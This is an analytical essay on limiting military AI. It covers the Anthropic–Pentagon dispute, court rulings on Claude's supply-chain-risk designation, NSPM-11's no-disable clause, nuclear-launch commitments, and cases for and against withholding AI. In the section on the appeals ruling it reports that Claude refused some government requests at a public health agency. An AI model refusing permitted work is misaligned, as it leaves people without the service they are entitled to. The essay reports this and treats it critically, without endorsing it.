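He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because, he wrote, today's most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough to select and engage targets without people. He wrote that using them this way would endanger American troops and civilians. But he called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital, thought fully autonomous ones might one day be vital too, and offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability. His statement contains no test results, so it does not show how often Claude would make mistakes if used in a weapon.

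The two exceptions were also too narrow to cover summarising intelligence or ranking targets for people who then decide, which is how US forces reportedly used Claude in Iran. So Anthropic's limits would not have ruled out using Claude on the target list that included the school in Minab.

The Pentagon objected to a company having any say over lawful operations. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, called its demand a "simple, commonsense request" in a statement quoted by Common Dreams. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank that sides with the Pentagon, likewise argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier's control over lawful uses creates uncertainty in operations. This concern is reasonable because officers have to know before a mission whether their software will do what they ask. But the limits on Claude were only contract terms. The California court found that Anthropic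 had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the second its product as essential. More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The bombing of Iran began the next day.

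### The designation and the lawsuits

The Pentagon formally notified Anthropic on 4 March. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, it then cancelled its contracts with the company, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor. Anthropic told the court that the Pentagon also required it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) had offered to do so at nominal cost so that troops would not lose their tools during a war.

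Because the Pentagon relied on two laws, Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the designation under one law was illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. She noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. By then, the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could secretly access deployed models, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

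The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. The majority accepted that the company might have "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, not on its motives, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

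*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority relied on Anthropic's training of the model and its theoretical ability to send updates. The judges also cited cases in which Claude had refused government requests. The refusals that government lawyers raised repeatedly in California occurred at a public health agency using the ordinary commercial version, so they are weak evidence of how the military versions behave. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

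Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) thinks the court will probably grant it, because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. By early December there was no public sign of a decision.

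The Pentagon has not softened its position. On 20 November, Under Secretary for Research and Engineering Emil Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He also said the company's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, a much broader ban than the two exceptions in the court record. He may have meant the stricter terms for commercial customers.

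### The clause against switching systems off

NSPM-11, the White House's June memorandum on AI in national security, deals with suppliers' control more generally. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that missions depend on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year.

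The clause guards against a supplier switching off a missile-defence crew's software during an attack, which could get the crew killed. It also helps keep test results valid, since an unapproved update could suddenly change a system's error rates.

Under the memorandum, a supplier that discovers its recogniser fails when a war moves to a new country can warn the Pentagon but cannot withdraw the software. The memorandum doesn't say what officials must do with such a warning. If a supplier instead trains a model to abstain on images from places where nobody has tested it, officials might see this as preventing use, much as the appeals court's majority saw the restrictions built into Claude.

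Both sides could avoid the second problem by agreeing in the contract when the system should abstain and who can override it, which would make the limit the government's own. The clause does not clearly forbid limits written only into the contract, because they do not stop the software from running. But Hegseth had already ordered in January that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use".

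Under current US policy, the Pentagon will not accept a supplier's veto over lawful missions, and the decision to withhold AI rests mainly with the government.

### What can be withheld

People who say that AI should stay out of a mission may mean quite different things.

| What is withheld | Example | What is still allowed |
|---|---|---|
| A function | Anthropic's bar on selecting and engaging targets without people | Summarising intelligence and ranking targets |
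| A target class | The Red Cross committee's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that attack people | Autonomous attacks on some military objects |
| An untested region | An approval limited to the desert where testers gathered their data | Use in that desert, and trials elsewhere |
| Nuclear launch decisions | Public commitments by several nuclear powers | AI in other military work, possibly including early warning |
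| All AI-based targeting | Human Rights Watch's proposed moratorium | Logistics, maintenance and training |

A regional limit is easier to keep than a ban on attacking people, because staff can check it against a map before a mission. The ban depends partly on how well the weapon identifies targets. A weapon approved only for vehicles may mistake a group of people for a vehicle, or hit a vehicle full of civilians.

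Human Rights Watch makes the broadest proposal in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in June. It asks states to stop using any AI system, including language models, "as the basis for targeting decisions" until they have put protections in place. These include rules on the data such systems use, human control at a speed people can manage, and requirements that systems be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. The briefing leaves out autonomous weapons because Human Rights Watch wants a separate treaty for those.

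The scope of "the basis" is unclear. It plainly covers a program that nominates buildings for attack, but probably not one that compares old target records with new images and flags some for an analyst to recheck, since that only gives reasons not to attack. The recommendations also make no exception for defence against missiles and drones, where the software's "target" may be a warhead seconds from hitting a barracks.

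### Nuclear launch decisions

Major powers have come closest to agreeing on a limit to AI's role in the use of nuclear weapons. The United States said in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review that it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined it in a similar commitment that year. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia did not take part in the joint 2022 commitment or the 2024 statement.

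None of these commitments is a treaty or provides for inspections. The Biden administration's 2024 guidance on AI in national security repeated the US rule about a human in the loop, but NSPM-11 rescinded that guidance and the memorandum behind it. The public text of NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons. Neither fact shows that the policy has changed, because the 2022 commitment was a separate document and NSPM-11 provides for a classified annex.

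The case for a permanent limit is unusually strong for nuclear attack warning because real attacks are rare. Suppose a warning system raises a false alarm once in ten years, and a real nuclear attack happens once in a thousand years. About 99% of the system's alarms would then be false. Testers also have no recordings of real nuclear attacks with which to measure its detection rate, so no local trial could ever provide the evidence for lifting the limit.

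The risk remains even when a person controls the launch, because a president with a few minutes to respond to an AI-generated warning may have no other information. The 2022 American wording addresses this risk better than the statement by Biden and Xi because it covers the actions that inform a decision as well as the decision itself.

### The case for withholding AI

The simplest reason to withhold AI from a new region is that nobody knows how often it will be wrong there. Human Rights Watch connects this to the legal rules on precautions, which assume that an attacker can foresee how a weapon or tool will perform in the circumstances of its use. On this view, an attacker who uses a tool without being able to anticipate its effects breaks the rules even if no civilian is hurt.

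A defender of AI can argue that an unmeasured error rate may be low, but accuracy has usually fallen when researchers or armed forces moved recognition software to unfamiliar places. The defender can argue more convincingly that nobody has measured how often analysts make mistakes in the new country either, so a force should test its analysts on the same local examples as the software. Because both arguments are about missing measurements, they support waiting for a test more than using the system without one.

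Another reason is that AI systems often fail without any sign that something is wrong. Software that looks for unfamiliar inputs misses many that differ only slightly from the training data. Judges who sided with the Pentagon raised a related concern about Claude in May. Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They were explaining why the Pentagon might distrust one supplier, but the government conceded in California that other black-box models are no safer in this respect, so the same concern applies to whatever model replaces Claude.

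A system does not have to detect its own failures if people keep it within tested limits. For example, a unit can switch off target selection when a drone crosses a border. This works for changes that staff can anticipate. It would not have helped at Minab, where the building was in the expected place but its use had changed years before.

A software error can also affect far more targets than one person's error, which rarely spreads as widely. Suppose 20 teams of analysts each choose 50 targets, and each team independently has a 10% chance of misunderstanding the guidance so badly that half of its targets are wrong. On average, 50 of the 1,000 targets will be wrong. If one program chooses all 1,000, with the same 10% chance of an error that makes half of them wrong, the average is still 50. But there is now a 10% chance that 500 targets will be wrong, while the chance that the separate teams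 choose more than 150 wrong targets is about 0.2%.

A flaw shared by every copy of a program, however, is easier to find and correct than flaws in separate teams. If half of the program's targets are wrong, carefully checking ten of them has a 99.9% chance of finding at least one mistake, and one correction then fixes every copy. Finding the flawed teams would require checking each team. The risk of repeated errors is a good reason to limit the number of attacks before a review, but it supports a complete ban only if nobody can find out quickly whether the targets were valid. That may well be the case after a strike in a hostile country.

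The last argument is about responsibility. Human Rights Watch warns that opaque systems, secret contracts and classified uses make it hard for victims to find out who is responsible and to obtain redress. In the Minab case, for example, some officers expected Maven to find outdated intelligence, while Palantir said this was not its job.

Opponents reply that the law already holds commanders responsible, whatever tools they use, and that software can keep better records of a decision than people do. Both points are correct, but those records help only people who are allowed to read them. Withholding AI would not solve that problem, because the Pentagon could still keep an investigation secret after a strike planned entirely on paper. The argument for withholding AI is strongest as a reason to assign each check to a named person before the software goes into use.

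### The case against withholding AI

People also make targeting mistakes, often for ordinary reasons. People created the false record at Minab and left it uncorrected for years, and Patriot crews accepted a wrong symbol on a screen. If AI makes fewer mistakes than the people it would replace, withholding it leads to more deaths.

Any claim that AI makes fewer mistakes than people needs evidence from the same targets in the same place. The best-known public comparison, of Maven with Army analysts, favoured the analysts, though it is now old and gives little detail. Human error is also a stronger argument for software that looks for mistakes in analysts' work than for software that proposes targets faster than analysts can check them, because a second check can help even if it is less accurate than the first.

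A related objection is that a force denied AI may turn to something less precise. NSPM-11 presents AI partly as a way to make operations precise and reduce harm to civilians. An invented example shows when this would be true:

- A drone that selects its own target hits the wrong vehicle in 10% of attacks, and each wrong hit kills two civilians, so it kills 0.2 civilians per attack on average.
- Artillery fired at the same kind of target kills 0.5 civilians per attack on average.

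In this example, withholding the drone would more than double the civilian deaths per attack. But if the drone's error rate rises above 25% in a new region, artillery becomes less harmful. If the drone is so convenient that the force makes 100 attacks instead of the 40 it would make with artillery, each method kills 20 civilians in total, even at the drone's lower error rate. The commander may also be able to wait.

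The most practical objection to withholding AI is that jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator. A drone that needs constant permission is then useless, which is why Ukrainian firms sell "last mile" guidance modules. But a weapon that loses contact can break off, continue towards the vehicle its operator has already chosen, or search for a new target, and only the search requires the weapon to select what to attack.

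A force could therefore withhold that function and keep most of the benefit of the guidance module. Amodei's distinction between partially and fully autonomous weapons allows for this. The weapon would then be unable to attack anything its operator had not seen before the link failed, such as a launcher that drives out of a shed. Commanders may accept that limit near a town but find it far too restrictive in an empty sea.

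Supporters of early use also argue that local data are hard to gather without it, because a force cannot learn how an enemy will hide from a system until it has used that system. Human Rights Watch warns that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another. It cites a Reuters report that Ukraine opened its battlefield data to allies' AI models in March.

This objection is partly right, because trials in which nobody acts on the output can't show how the enemy would react. But they can supply much of the other missing information, and attacks are a poor way to collect it. Attacks provide information mainly about the objects the system selected, and a strike may destroy the evidence of what the object was. Human Rights Watch accepts that developers should improve systems step by step, but says they must not do so on the battlefield, against real people, in place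 of testing.

The objection most relevant to this war is that an adversary may move to wherever AI is withheld. Suppose a force finds 60% of the enemy launchers in areas where it uses AI and 40% of those in other areas. An enemy who knows the boundary can put all its launchers where the force doesn't use AI, and the force will then find only 40% of them. Iran widened its attacks to new countries and targets in 2026, so an enemy could realistically choose where to fight.

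Lifting the limit might not restore the 60% detection rate, though, because that figure comes from the tested area. In the new area, the same software might find 45% of the launchers and flag far more civilian lorries. An enemy can take advantage of untested software as well as a lack of software, for instance by mixing launchers with vehicles that look like them. The force can respond better by testing the software in likely areas before fighting reaches them, sending more analysts and aircraft, and keeping the list of approved places secret.

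If the limits were secret, however, outsiders could not check whether the force had kept to them. A government could publish the rule, for example that a weapon may select targets only in places where testers have approved it, and show the list of places only to legislators with security clearance.

### Permanent bans, local tests and compulsory pauses

Some of these arguments are reasons never to use AI for a task, while others are reasons to wait for evidence or to stop when something goes wrong.

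| Kind of limit | When it starts | When it ends | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | Before any use | Never, unless states change the rule | Stays in force even if the technology becomes reliable |
| Ban lifted by local testing | When a system reaches a new region or target class | When the system passes a test there | Depends on honest tests and enough local examples |
| Compulsory pause | After grave civilian harm | After an independent review | People have already died |

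A permanent ban makes most sense where no test could establish whether AI is fit for the mission, or where one mistake would be catastrophic, as with nuclear launch. It is also simple to state and harder to weaken in a crisis. Amodei based Anthropic's refusal on what "today's technology" can do and offered to help improve that technology, so the refusal was not a permanent ban.

For most targeting software, the problem is missing evidence, which a local test can supply. Human Rights Watch's moratorium is also temporary, but its conditions apply to systems and states in general. A state could meet them all with tests from one country and then use the system in another, unless it took "reliability" to mean reliability in each place. A rule tied to the region would directly address the accuracy losses that researchers have measured.

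However much data local testing uses, the enemy or the guidance may change the week after a system passes. A compulsory pause is meant for failures that no test predicted. Brian Hudson proposes one in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article for Foreign Policy In Focus. He borrows the idea from software engineering, where a team may stop releasing new features once a service exceeds an agreed failure limit.

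Under Hudson's rule, if there were credible evidence of grave civilian harm, the AI system would be suspended from comparable missions. Independent reviewers would examine the data and the approval process, and the Pentagon would have to explain the system's role in public. He does not want to treat every civilian death as a crime or ban all military AI.

The pace of a modern air campaign limits what such a rule can prevent. Suppose 2% of attacks hit the wrong object, and investigators can document a quarter of those mistakes. On average, a force would make 200 attacks before the first documented mistake. US forces struck 300 to 500 targets a day in Iran after the tenth day, so they would have made 200 attacks within a day. If investigators then needed a week to confirm the mistake, a force striking 400 targets a day would make 2,800 more attacks in that time, about 56 of them on the wrong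 object.

The rule could still have been useful after Minab. By early March, a preliminary US review had found that American forces were likely responsible, and the campaign went on for another month. A pause on attacking fixed sites listed in old records would have given staff time to recheck them. Reviewers might have concluded that the database was at fault and allowed Maven to be used again for other work. Hudson says Maven supported almost all US strikes in Iran. If so, the definition of "comparable missions" would determine whether a pause stopped a small part of the campaign or nearly all of it.

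A pause also gives officials a reason to deny that harm was grave or that AI was involved, and an enemy might fake evidence to stop an effective system. Independent reviewers and a short time limit on the first suspension would reduce both problems. The Red Cross committee, whose advice Hudson cites, recommends retesting or suspending AI systems when concerns arise about their reliability, safety or legality. Following this advice could lead to earlier action, because a rise in near misses would be enough to justify either step.

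None of this is law in the United States. According to Hudson, the House committee's defence bill would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to software that influences target development and recommendations to attack. The bill would bring programs like Maven under clearer rules but would not require a pause after civilian deaths.

### Judging one system at a time

Wood, Robbins and colleagues want critics to name the system they object to, so they would probably find most of these limits too broad. Anyone who argues about "military AI" in general treats a program that finds errors in records the same as one that chooses people to kill. Human Rights Watch agrees in part, saying in its briefing that AI is not a single weapon and that different uses raise different concerns and need different responses.

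This does not quite contradict its moratorium, which covers only the use of AI for targeting. But targeting includes very different systems. A crew using a classifier to intercept missiles over a base has little time to review its output, and people on the base may die if the crew does nothing. There is usually time to test a recogniser locally before using it to search another country for launchers. Local testing may not be enough for a program that scores people by their phone contacts, because officials may disagree about who counts as a member of the targeted group.

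In the dispute with Anthropic, Amodei claimed that frontier models such as Claude are too unreliable to run a fully autonomous weapon. That could be true even if a simpler program, made to recognise one kind of radar signal, is reliable enough. Evidence for the simpler program would not show that the Pentagon could safely give Claude the same job.

Reviewing each system separately takes staff, however, and the Pentagon has few for responsible AI. If reviewers fall behind, a rule that allows everything until somebody objects will let untested systems into use. A rule that forbids using a system for targeting in a new region until it has passed a test there makes those who want to use the system responsible for getting it tested. The rule can still exempt particular systems, such as missile defences.

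Modern systems also work in chains. One program detects an object, another merges the detection with other intelligence, and a language model may then summarise the result for an officer. If each is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only about 86% of the time. The errors may not be independent, since a wrong label at the start can cause errors in every later step. Reviewers therefore have to test each program on its own and also test the whole chain in the new region, with the officers who will use it.
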